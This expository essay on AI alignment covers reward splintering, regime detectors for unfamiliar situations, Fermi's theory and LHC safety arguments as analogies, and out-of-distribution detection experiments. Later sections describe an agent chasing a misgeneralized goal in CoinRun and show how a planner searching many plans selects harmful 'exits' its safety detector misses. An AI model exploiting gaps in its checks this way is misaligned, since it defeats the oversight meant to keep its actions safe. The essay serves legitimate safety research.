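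The sum keeps the penalty at every level of R. This penalty works like K in the workshop, except that it increases with improbability. Like K, it has to be large enough, and in this example the agent chooses ordinary people only if α is above about 0.12.

Both formulas have trouble with environments that the original model gives zero probability. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the sum has the same trouble ranking plans as a rule that makes exits infinitely bad. Armstrong suggested putting a lower limit on R_M and grouping similar environments together. Grouping matters because a more detailed description always has a lower probability. If the model distinguished a trillion equally likely versions of the ordinary world, each would have a probability of 10⁻¹³, and the agent would prefer the robots even with α = 1.

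He nevertheless thought the product "almost certainly too restrictive to be of use", and gave time as an example. If the date is one of the features, every state after the end of training has a probability of zero. With the sum and no lower limit, every plan then scores minus infinity. With a lower limit, every plan gets the same penalty, so the agent goes back to preferring the robots. The reward would also penalize people for lacking some feature that everyone in the training examples happened to share.

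Armstrong proposed two repairs. Designers could add more examples, including robots marked as bad, so that R itself would cover the difference. They could also let chosen features, such as the date, vary without penalty. Similarly, a medical agent trained on typical healthy people might learn that digestion can fail while brain activity continues, and that it should care about the brain. He warned that each extra freedom gives the agent more ways to go wrong.

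It can be hard to choose which features to exempt from the ban. Armstrong described an automatic taxi that learns from trips in which all the passengers survived and all the cars were yellow. These trips give it no basis for treating survival as more important than color. The designers have to specify that the color may vary but the passengers must survive, which is the kind of decision the ban was meant to avoid.

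A capable agent might also make an unfamiliar world look familiar. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* considers an AI that aims for typical consequences. It objects that if the AI has superhuman ability, this goal reduces to consequences that seem typical to a human observer, which the AI could achieve with robots that pass for people.

### The price of avoidance

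In 2021 Armstrong gave a stronger reason for caution about what he now called morally underdefined situations. In most of his earlier examples, a wrong decision would probably not be a disaster, but some situations involve both a huge possible good and a huge possible harm. Technology for copying human minds into computers, for example, might end death and most suffering, but the copies might have subtly different personalities, or might lose their memories over a year of subjective time, with only stored images and videos to replace them. People would want to decide what they were willing to accept before anyone made the copies, because afterwards it might be too late to act on an argument they had missed.

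He also asked how much risk people would accept to avoid such situations, for example whether they would accept a 1% higher risk of human extinction to avoid flawed copies or a species of willing slaves. An agent under a hard prohibition would accept even a 50% increase.

Sometimes nobody can avoid such a situation. Armstrong's favorite example was the start of the American Civil War, when the Constitution seemed to rule out secession but did not settle whether the president could prevent it. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. Both positions extended the law to a case it had not covered, and doing nothing would have meant choosing Buchanan's.

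An absolute ban on splintering the concept of death would also have prevented heart transplants. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, recall that people once defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then doctors learned to operate on patients whose hearts had stopped but who would be walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Under the 2019 rule, the unfamiliarity of the first transplant would have counted against it, but the wish to save the patient could have outweighed this. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending a concept to new conditions, with as much of its meaning preserved as possible, rather than avoiding those conditions. Doctors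 did this when they redefined death in terms of the brain.

Extending values to new situations had become Armstrong's main answer to splintering. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* repeats his claim that a full understanding of how to extend values is necessary and almost sufficient for AI alignment, because morally underdefined situations exist. In 2019 he had treated these situations mainly as something to avoid.

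One reason for the change may be that splintering is too common to avoid. In the 2022 podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, keeps reaching lengths it has never had. Past evidence can't rule out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but he thought an agent could ignore such reversals unless something in human preferences pointed towards them. It could not ignore a change that switched off everyone's consciousness, and telling the two cases apart takes human judgment about what matters.

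*Reward splintering for AI design* recommends that an agent become conservative or ask people for advice when splintering matters. Advice stops being useful once the agent can predict the answer to each question, because it can then choose its own reward by choosing what to ask. A conservative agent looks for a plan that does reasonably well under every plausible reading of its goal. Suppose an agent trained on videos of happy people cannot tell whether to make people happy or to make more videos. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the amounts of happiness and videos, and each amount grows in proportion to the money spent on it, the agent will spend half its budget on each, so people will still end up happier despite the money spent on pointless videos.

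Armstrong told Filan that this kind of compromise doesn't really work when the readings are direct opposites, because any gain under one is a loss under the other. He hadn't entirely given up on avoidance, which might still be the better response there. If chimpanzees became intelligent enough to live in modern society, he said, the definition of human rights would be harder to apply. People could extend those rights to the chimpanzees, or they could prevent such cases from arising, which would also restrict what other people may create.

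## Fermi's theory of the weak force and what a theory can say about its own limits

An agent that has only the old theory cannot use Armstrong's test for splintering, so it would have to find the edge of D from that theory alone. Some theories make this possible because they give absurd results when extended too far. A standard example is Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force. Physicists have since replaced it, so we can compare the point where its results become absurd with the point where it actually failed.

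### Where the probabilities exceed one

The weak force causes beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Antineutrinos are very light and hardly interact with anything. In 1933 Fermi proposed that the four particles in beta decay all meet at a single point. One number, the Fermi constant G_F, gives the strength of this contact. It is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV², where a GeV is slightly more than the energy in a proton's mass. By the 1960s the theory agreed with many experiments on decays and a few on collisions. According to *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (Hořejší, 2022), these tests covered only energies below about 1 GeV.

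Willenbrock shows in *Higgs Physics*, from the units alone, why the theory cannot work at every energy. Quantum theory gives each reaction an amplitude, a number whose square determines how probable the reaction is. The amplitude has no units and G_F has units of one over energy squared, so the leading term must be proportional to G_F × E², where E is the energy. The next term is proportional to G_F² × E⁴, and so on. At low energies G_F × E² is tiny, so only the leading term matters. When G_F × E² gets close to one, all the terms matter equally. They contain an unlimited number of constants that only experiments can determine, so the theory no longer predicts anything.

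Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, calculate the limit for one reaction. A muon neutrino hits an electron, and the two turn into an electron neutrino and a muon, which is a heavier relative of the electron. For collisions without angular momentum, which are roughly the head-on ones, the amplitude is

a₀ = G_F × s / (π√2)

where s is the square of the total energy, measured by an observer for whom the two particles have equal and opposite momentum. With a₀ defined in this way, the probability of the reaction is a₀², so a₀ can't be larger than 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives

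√s = √(π√2 / G_F) = √(4.443 / 0.00001166) ≈ 617 GeV

At 1 GeV the formula gives a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². At 1,000 GeV it gives 6.9, which cannot be a probability.

*Electroweak effective lagrangians* explains that a calculated probability above one means the interaction has become too strong for the method of calculation. That is enough for a regime detector, which needs a reliable sign that the theory's predictions have failed. The agent can get this sign without a finer model, from G_F, which physicists measure by timing the decay of muons at about 0.1 GeV. It works at an energy hundreds of times higher than any at which the theory had been tested.

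### How large the margin should have been

Fermi's theory fails well below 617 GeV. In the electroweak theory that replaced it, the particles exchange a W boson, which has a mass of 80.4 GeV, instead of meeting at a point. Fermi's amplitude is too large by a factor of 1 + (Q/80.4)², where Q is the momentum, in GeV, that passes between the particles. The error is about 1% when Q is 8 GeV, and the amplitude is twice what it should be when Q is 80.4 GeV. But for a collision energy of 80.4 GeV, Fermi's formula gives a probability of about 0.0003, which looks reasonable.

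Therefore, 617 GeV is only an upper bound on the energies at which the theory can work, and a cautious agent would have stopped at some fraction of it. To stay below the mass of the W, the agent would have needed a safety factor of 617/80.4, or about 7.7. To keep the error in the amplitude below 1%, it would have needed a factor of about 77.

Fermi's theory gives no way to calculate either factor. In electroweak theory, G_F/√2 = g²/(8M²), where M is the mass of the W and g measures how strongly other particles interact with it. Combining this with the formula for the limit gives

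617 GeV / M = √(8π) / g ≈ 5 / g

The measured value of g is about 0.65, which gives the factor of 7.7. But experiments at low energy determine only the ratio of g to M, so a light W that interacts weakly looks the same as a heavy one that interacts strongly. *On the Validity of the Effective Field Theory Approach* (2016) gives the possible range. If g had been about 0.001, the theory would have failed just above the mass of the muon, and the agent would have needed a safety factor of about 5,000. If g had been as large as possible, the W could have had a mass of 1,500 GeV, and the calculations would have broken down at energies well below that.

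The agent might try to learn a suitable factor from other theories. Willenbrock's second example is the theory of pions, particles that feel the strong nuclear force. The same kind of calculation puts its limit at about 0.45 GeV, and new particles start to appear around that energy because the underlying force is strong. An agent that had learned from pions that such limits are accurate would have trusted Fermi's theory up to an energy almost eight times the mass of the W.

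Precise data can lower the bound. In the late 1960s the Soviet physicists Boris Ioffe and Evgeny Shabalin used the theory's higher-order terms to calculate the rates of certain kaon reactions. Experiments had shown that these reactions were extremely rare, and the calculation agreed only if the theory had a cutoff of a few GeV. The theory lacked a fourth kind of quark, which physicists found in 1974 in a particle with a mass of about 3 GeV. The cutoff of a few GeV was a far better warning than 617 GeV, but finding it required measurements of the right reactions.

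### A reaction missing from the theory

In Fermi's theory, a muon neutrino that hits an atomic nucleus always turns into a muon, which leaves a visible track in a detector. Electroweak theory has a term that Fermi's theory lacked, for neutral currents, in which the neutrino gives up some of its energy but remains a neutrino.

In 1973 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found neutral currents. They used Gargamelle, a 4.8-meter-long chamber of liquid Freon in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. According to *The Discovery of the W and Z Bosons* (Di Lella, 2025), most of the evidence came from collisions with nuclei. A neutrino beam produced about 21 events without a muon for every 100 with one, and an antineutrino beam produced about 45.

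The particles in the beam had energies of 1 to 10 GeV. When a 10 GeV neutrino hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into moving the pair forward, so the collision energy √s is only about 4.4 GeV, 140 times below the theory's own limit. In one event in the chamber, an antineutrino knocked a single electron forwards and left no other trace. The physicists expected only 0.03 such events from other causes. An electron is so light that a 10 GeV antineutrino hits it with a collision energy of about 0.1 GeV, some 6,000 times below the limit. A safety factor of 5,000 would still have allowed this collision, and so would a rule that kept the agent to energies at which physicists had already tested the theory.

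Suppose an agent runs the beam, and its goal is to get as many neutrinos as possible to interact. In Fermi's theory every interaction produces a muon, so the agent can measure its success by counting muons. When it switches on the beam, there are about 121 interactions for every 100 muons. Its goal has splintered, even though every energy in the experiment was far below the limit.

The agent could also treat surprising data as a sign that it has left D. This can only work after the agent has left, and may not work even then. Detectors had recorded events without muons throughout the 1960s, but physicists could explain them within the old theory. A neutrino could hit the shielding near the detector and produce a muon, which escaped, and a neutron, which entered the detector and caused the event. To rule this out, the Gargamelle collaboration studied events that neutrons had definitely caused.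 These usually had less than 0.5 GeV of visible energy, and their positions along the chamber fitted the distance that a neutron typically travels. The new events had more than 1 GeV and were spread evenly through the chamber, as neutrino collisions should be. *Neutrino. History of a unique particle* (2012) recalls that many physicists did not believe the result for about a year, until Gargamelle had twice as much data and an American experiment had confirmed it. An agent that stopped its beam after every event without a muon would have noticed neutral currents sooner, but it would also have stopped whenever a stray neutron caused such an event.

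Perhaps the agent should have asked what experiments had excluded. *From Many Models to ONE THEORY* (2025) points out that they had ruled out only neutral currents that change a property called strangeness. An agent could keep a list of reactions that its theory forbids but nobody has looked for, and treat any plan that might produce one as a possible exit. But the list would be endless, and almost any plan might produce some reaction on it.

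### States that the theory cannot describe

Fermi's theory includes neutrinos and electrons, so it can describe neutral currents, although it gives them the wrong probability. It cannot describe a state that contains a W boson. Physicists at CERN first produced W bosons in 1982 and identified them from events with an energetic electron on one side and missing momentum on the other, where a neutrino had escaped. An agent using Fermi's theory could record the electrons and infer the neutrinos, and at certain energies it would find more of them than the theory predicts, but its model would have no state for the W boson that decayed into them.

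Fermi's theory predicts one limit of its own validity, at 617 GeV. It does not predict neutral currents, which appear only as unexpected data, and it cannot represent a W boson at all, although the particles a W decays into are familiar.

An exit might also start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that grows at the speed of light, if empty space is not already in its lowest possible energy state and the disturbance is violent enough. The particles in the agent's theory might not exist inside the bubble. The agent could not describe this state or calculate its probability, and it would get no surprising data to learn from, because the bubble would arrive as fast as any signal from it.

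### Collisions that have already happened

Physicists had to consider this possibility before they started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the CERN accelerator that collides protons at higher energies than any before it. Critics also worried about small black holes that might swallow the Earth, and about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing equally violent collisions for billions of years.

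They supported this with a simple calculation. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10⁸ GeV hits a proton at rest, the collision energy is the same as when two 7,000 GeV protons collide head-on in the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least this energy hit each square centimeter of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface area of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimeters and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so more than 3 × 10²² of them have hit it. The LHC program was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors combined, so the Earth has already survived the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programs. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

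This argument is attractive for an agent under the ban because it doesn't require a description of the states outside D. If such collisions could start a vacuum bubble, or some other disaster nobody has thought of, they would have done so already. The agent could apply the same test to its own plans and allow only those that resemble events that have often happened without harm. But the Earth's survival is evidence only about disasters large enough to destroy it. Neutral currents had also been happening for billions of years, and the agent in charge of the beam could not have learned from this that muons were a poor measure of interactions.

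It is also hard to say when two events are alike. A heavy particle produced by a head-on collision of two LHC protons may be almost at rest, whereas one produced by a cosmic ray keeps moving at close to the speed of light. The fast particle might pass harmlessly through the Earth, while the slow one might stay and grow. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues answered that the Earth would have stopped any charged ones produced by cosmic rays. For neutral ones, they relied on an analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole and still exist. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that Giddings and Mangano could not guarantee that the Earth itself would trap such black holes in every scenario. Physicists needed theories of electricity, gravity and stars to decide which differences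 between the collisions mattered, even though the argument was supposed to avoid relying on theory.

The Earth's survival is also biased evidence. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed, because a destroyed planet has no observers. After correcting for this bias, they put the risk from accelerators at less than 10⁻¹² per year. By then the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in New York State, had been running for five years, relying on a safety report that overlooked the problem.

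### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this oversight as evidence for a general point about very small risks. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is correct. When this number is tiny, the chance that the argument is wrong and a disaster occurs can be much larger.

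One analysis behind the RHIC safety report put the risk from strangelets at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in its argument, and suggested that even a chance of error of one in 10,000 at each step would make the whole argument about 0.3% likely to contain a mistake. Suppose the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand if there is a mistake, which is the figure they used in a separate example. The formula then gives

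2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.997 + 0.001 × 0.003 ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶

which is 1,500 times the calculated risk. An agent that accepted exit chances of up to one in a million would have approved the collider on the report's figure and rejected it on the corrected one. A more impressive calculation would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. If this number replaced 2 × 10⁻⁹ in the example, the total would still be about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

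Ord and colleagues distinguished between mistakes in the calculation, the model, and the underlying theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. Kelvin's mistake is the closest to the case of neutral currents because his theory also lacked a whole process, which checking his arithmetic would not have revealed.

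The weakest part of their argument is the estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They admitted that nobody has much idea what this number is. A flawed argument can easily have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, for instance, they still found the risk negligible. If the chance of disaster given a mistake were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the correction in the example would hardly matter. But a very low value also needs a supporting argument, which might be flawed too.

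A second safety argument can reduce the problem. If it were as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance that both were wrong would be about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the total risk in the example would fall to about 10⁻⁸. Giddings and Mangano combined several arguments. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays produced. If they also lost their charge, the survival of dense stars would still be evidence against any danger. But arguments that share a theory can fail together. For example, if several estimates of the Earth's age had all left out radioactivity, they would all have been wrong.

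Some critics objected that this reasoning would prohibit everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for an agent that compares the expected losses of its options, but not for one with a fixed limit on the chance of exit, because the limit applies to each plan separately. If unknown flaws in the agent's theory give every plan at least a one-in-a-million chance of exit, and the limit is one in a billion, the limit forbids both dropping the pencil and holding on to it.

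## The mirror-imaged dog and detectors built from old concepts

Fermi's theory gives an impossible probability above 617 GeV, so an agent that relies on it gets at least one warning. Everyday concepts such as health have no formula that can fail so visibly. An agent that must keep a dog healthy needs some other way to tell when its idea of health has stopped working.

AI alignment researchers have debated this problem using a thought experiment. A robot surgeon operates on a pet dog, following a plan that swaps left and right throughout the dog's body, down to the molecules. The organs work as well as before, because chemistry works the same way in a mirror. But many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses only one. The mirrored dog's enzymes fit the wrong form, so it cannot digest ordinary food, and it starves. An autopsy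 finds every organ in good condition. To an owner who has never heard of left- and right-handed molecules, the dog seems to recover from the operation and then die for no reason.

Nobody would mind if the robot mirror-imaged a diamond, because the atoms in a perfect diamond have the same arrangement as in its mirror image. Rotating the dog or carrying it into the next room is harmless too. The designers could add a rule against mirror-imaging, but the owner in the story would not have known to ask for one, and the next harmful change might be something else.

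According to the argument built on this example, no system can tell which changes go too far without knowing what people value. Gloves are a clearer example than diamonds. Mirroring the right glove of a pair produces two left gloves. The same physical change ruins the pair for someone who wants to wear them but doesn't matter to someone who wants the wool.

The dog is a weaker example, because a robot that predicts the future well would foresee the dog's death. If the goal is for the dog to be alive in a year, the old concepts are enough to reject the plan. But if the robot also mirrors a lifetime's supply of dog food, the dog survives and depends on that supply for the rest of its life. The concept of a healthy dog doesn't settle whether this outcome is acceptable. The owner might accept it if the operation cured a fatal disease but refuse it if the operation fixed a limp.

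People extend concepts in the same way. The organizers of a paragliding event sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed, until a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The newcomer belonged with the unlicensed pilots if the organizers cared about the law, and with the licensed ones if they cared about safety. They easily decided by considering what the distinction was for.

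### Reporters that never wrongly answer yes

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, introduced a setting that makes the argument more precise. A machine guards a diamond in a vault. A program called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show if the machine carries out a given plan. Since a camera can show a diamond that is no longer there, another program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" People can answer this reliably for easy plans, such as those that use only one of the vault's motors, and the reporter has to learn from these.

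A reporter is conservative if it never answers yes when the truth is no, though it may answer no when the truth is yes. An agent under the ban could use such a reporter as its regime detector by asking it whether a plan keeps the world inside D. The reporter would reject some harmless plans, but it would never approve a plan that takes the world outside D.

A reporter can easily be conservative without being useful. One that always answers no is conservative, but it stops the agent from doing anything. One that memorizes people's answers and rejects everything else is also conservative, but it adds nothing to what people already know. The argument therefore also requires the reporter to be helpful, meaning that it answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.

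Suppose some method always finds a reporter that is both conservative and helpful. The designers start with an easy set E₀ and use the method to get a reporter. Every case this reporter approves is correctly approved, so they can add the newly approved cases to E₀ as training examples, which gives a larger set E₁. They apply the method to E₁, and so on. They keep all the reporters and count a plan as approved if any of them approves it. The combination is still conservative because none of the reporters wrongly approves a plan.

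Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, 3,000 of them keep the diamond in the vault, and people can confirm 500 of those. Each round correctly approves at least one more plan, so after at most 2,500 rounds the combined reporter approves all 3,000. It rejects the other 7,000 by default, so it is right about every plan. If there are infinitely many plans, adding them one at a time might never reach some of them, and the argument's proponents did not prove that it would reach them all.

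This result looks too good, because a method that could extend its answers by even one case could apparently extend them to every case, including ones where people would have to rethink what they meant by "diamond" or "healthy". People rethink concepts according to their values, but the original examples contained only plain facts about motors and vaults. The proponents concluded, from an informal argument and without a proof, that no method can offer both guarantees from a limited set of easy examples.

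They also suspected that the argument would survive a much weaker safety guarantee, but this seems doubtful. If each round has a 0.1% chance of producing a reporter that wrongly answers yes to something, and the rounds are independent, the chance that 1,000 rounds all go well is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 2,500 rounds it is about 8%. The chance would be lower in practice, since one wrong answer becomes a training example for all later rounds. A very reliable but imperfect method therefore does not lead to a reporter that knows everything, so the argument gives no reason to think such a method is impossible.

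### Replies to the iteration argument

Several readers thought the argument fails even for perfect guarantees. One pointed out that the true concept does not have to cover every case. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is still in the vault. A reporter could answer "ambiguous," and a planner could still find plenty of plans where the answer is a clear yes. Similarly, someone who wants nobody to burn in a volcano does not first need to decide which of all possible arrangements of molecules are people.

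This reply nearly defends the ban, because the robot surgeon does not need a theory of mirrored dogs if it has one ordinary operation that clearly works. But it does need to recognize that the mirrored dog is an unclear case, and by the owner's tests the dog is clearly healthy.

Another reader objected that the argument switches between two kinds of cases. Its definitions apply only to cases where the question has an objective answer, but its conclusion, that the method must contain information about values, relies on cases where the answer depends on values. If the designers exclude the value-dependent cases, the iteration ends with a reporter that is right about all the clear cases, which is impressive but not paradoxical. There was never much reason to believe the method could work on the value-dependent cases if the designers include them.

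That seems right as a criticism of the argument, but it does not help the agent much. Someone still has to separate the cases with objective answers from the rest. The line between them is the boundary of D, which the regime detector was supposed to find.

A more practical suggestion is that known examples have a safe closure, a larger set of cases that a system can reach from them using only weak assumptions. Logical consequences are the simplest members. If the diamond is in a box and the box is in the vault, the diamond is in the vault, regardless of what anyone values. The iteration would then stop at the edge of this closure instead of covering every case. The closure might be large, because people cannot check many plans, such as those with too many steps, even though the meaning of the question is clear.

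What belongs in the closure for dogs is less obvious. Moving a dog is usually harmless, but moving it ten kilometers straight up would kill it. A strict detector could reject anything that differs from the examples in any respect it can represent. It would reject the mirrored dog because the dog's heart is on the wrong side, which has nothing to do with why the dog starves. It would also reject the few real dogs that are born with their organs reversed and live normally. It would approve a dog whose molecules the robot had mirrored while leaving each organ in its usual place.

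### Splintering as a detector

Armstrong's test for splintering requires a finer model, but the agent may acquire one as it learns. In another version of his factory example, the agent learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs, and in training every cube happens to contain palladium and every egg vanadium. Later the agent acquires a metal sensor and finds that many cubes elsewhere contain vanadium. Its concept of a cube of the right kind splinters, so the agent can tell that it has left its training conditions, even though nobody was checking for metals during training.

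Until it has the sensor, though, it sorts vanadium cubes without raising an alarm. Likewise, if the robot surgeon's model has no feature for the handedness of molecules, the robot represents the mirrored dog with its organs in place as the same state as an ordinary dog, and nothing can splinter. The robot raises the alarm only when it learns the chemistry, and the dog may have died by then.

A reader of Armstrong's proposal made a related point with an image classifier trained on black cats and white dogs. The classifier learns to tell them apart by color. If someone then shows it a white cat, it is working outside its training conditions and will probably give the wrong answer. But its model has not changed, so a test that compares an old model with a new one has nothing to compare.

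The robot could learn biochemistry before it operates. It would know that all the dogs in its examples had molecules of the same handedness, and would flag the plan. It would also know that they had all lived at normal gravity, had similar gut bacteria and had never eaten kangaroo. Suppose 1,000 features never varied in training, and each plan has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each one. The chance that a plan changes at least one is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To avoid rejecting most plans, the robot has to know which features matter, and the argument from values applies again.

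Two models with different features can detect some exits that each would miss alone. Suppose one classifier uses only color and another uses only shape. They agree on every red cube and blue egg. Neither would flag a red egg as unusual, but they would classify it differently, and an agent could treat that disagreement as an alarm. The molecules that give spearmint and caraway their different smells are mirror images of each other, so another dog might notice that something was wrong with the mirrored one. Comparing models doesn't help if they all lack the relevant feature, as every human model of the dog does in the story.

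### Experiments with unfamiliar images

Many detectors try to flag unfamiliar inputs using only what a system has learned from familiar ones. A natural approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable each possible image is, and flag images with low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a model trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. The test compared new photos of the same kinds of object with images of house numbers, which were also new to the model. The new photos averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, where a dimension is one color value of one pixel, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so the model rated the house numbers as more probable.

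Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colors, or 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. This means the probability density of a typical house number was around 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical photo. Almost the whole set of house numbers was shifted in the same direction, so a few odd images did not cause the difference. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect with two other kinds of generative model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to the photos.

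Even in a simple case, an image can have high probability density without being familiar. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 values varied independently around medium gray, following a bell curve. The most probable image would be uniformly gray, with a density about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical image, but in practice nobody would ever see an image close to uniformly gray. This is a problem for Armstrong's feature-preserving reward, which is the logarithm of an environment's probability. If Glow supplied the probabilities, an agent pursuing this reward would replace its familiar photos with pictures of house numbers.

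The other common approach is to reuse a classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Their detector used the classifier's learned features to measure how far each image was from the training images. The chance that it rated a random dog as less familiar than a random image of a known kind was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier had learned enough about cats to tell them from airplanes and trucks, but those features barely separate cats from dogs. The dog owner's tests of health fail for the same reason, because they only ever had to separate healthy dogs from sick ones.

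Other detectors flag an image when the classifier's confidence is low. Li and colleagues tested such detectors on 14 classifiers trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones also passed on average. Confidence measures how strongly the classifier favors one of its labels over the others, so it can be low for a familiar photo of a desk with several objects on it and high for an unfamiliar texture of stripes.

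Larger models do somewhat better. The largest model that Li and colleagues tested had learned from images collected across the internet. To estimate the best that any detector could do with this model's features, they trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector would not have. On a difficult test, the classifier still ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

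Designers could also give the system examples of unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, because it had learned the class from cups and skyscrapers, and hamsters and mice are more like porcupines.

A calculation shows why even perfect knowledge of the familiar cases is not enough. Li and colleagues considered a single measurement whose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and whose unfamiliar values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector built only from the exact familiar curve flags values far from 0 in either direction. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar value, it ranks them correctly about 85% of the time. A detector that treats higher values as less familiar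 is right about 92% of the time, although it models the familiar values badly. It does better because it uses the direction in which the unfamiliar values lie, and an agent that has never left D has no data about that direction.

However, some unfamiliar inputs lie inside D. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and over 95% of the examples from another dataset passed as familiar. The task is the same in that dataset and only the source of the sentences differs, so the model's concepts still apply and a regime detector arguably should let the examples pass. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should flag a given kind of change or handle it. When they trained a classifier to be unsure about unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than ten percentage points.

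These systems only label inputs, whereas an agent also acts on its labels. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment, published in 2026, with the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters move the coin to a random place, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. The goals of collecting the coin and reaching the wall fit the training levels equally well, so the agent's goal has splintered.

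The experimenters let the agent hand over control to a mentor who knew the real goal, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. One method trained several models and asked for help when they disagreed. Another learned a boundary around the familiar inputs. Neither did better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors usually have to detect.

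Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when it was not confident about its next action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent that has run past the coin is stuck at the wall, and the longer it stays there, the more likely it is to have asked for help. As Plaut points out, this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. An agent that tears atoms apart before it asks for help has already broken the ban.

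### When a planner searches past the detector

The experiments measured how often a detector fails on inputs that someone else had chosen, but a planner chooses its own. A search through every possible rearrangement of a dog's molecules includes the plan of mirroring the dog, which no surgeon would think of. The planner will select that plan if it scores well and the detector doesn't flag it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of an agent's possible plans lead to an exit. Its detector approves 95% of the safe plans and only 1% of those that lead to an exit, which is much better than the detectors Li and colleagues tested. About one approved plan in 9,400 then leads to an exit. The agent estimates each plan's yield and carries out the approved plan with the highest estimate. The estimates for safe plans follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For plans that lead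 to an exit, the standard deviation is 3, because estimates are less reliable there, as with Armstrong's distant situations.

| Plans searched | Exits approved, on average | Chance that the chosen plan is an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | over 99% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. With a million plans, the best safe plan has an estimated yield of about 4.9, but the detector misses about 100 exits, and about 5% of those have a higher estimate. The result depends on estimates varying more outside D than inside it. If they varied equally, the agent would choose an exit only once in 9,400 times, however long it searched.

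*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a theorem which suggests that such failures do not depend on a particular choice of numbers. If two reward functions do not rank all policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) the same way, and neither function is constant, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem requires only that the agent can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this.

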